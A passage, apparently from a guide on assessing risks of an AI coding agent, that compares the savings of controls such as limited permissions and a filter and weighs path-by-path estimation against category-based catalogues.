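Limited permissions are the best first purchase, with a net saving of $90,000 compared with $35,000 for the filter. They also change how much the other measures would save. The package list and the filter are still worth buying afterwards, but the better model now costs more than it saves. The savings in the third column add up to $329,000, more than the $250,000 the company stood to lose.

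This method needs many more estimates than a ranking by category. Four paths and four controls require four losses, four costs and sixteen judgements about how much each control helps, and most of these would be guesses. A real agent with six sources of input, five tools and four kinds of possible harm has 120 combinations. At an hour each, they would take one person three weeks, and part of that work is out of date as soon as someone connects another tool. Two companies will also draw their paths differently, so a regulator can't easily compare their results.

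Categories still help a team find paths, because a team relying only on its own imagination will miss some. A small company could check which risks in a published catalogue apply to it, then trace full paths only for actions it can't undo. For the coding agent, these include installing a package, since removing the package doesn't undo the theft of a password.
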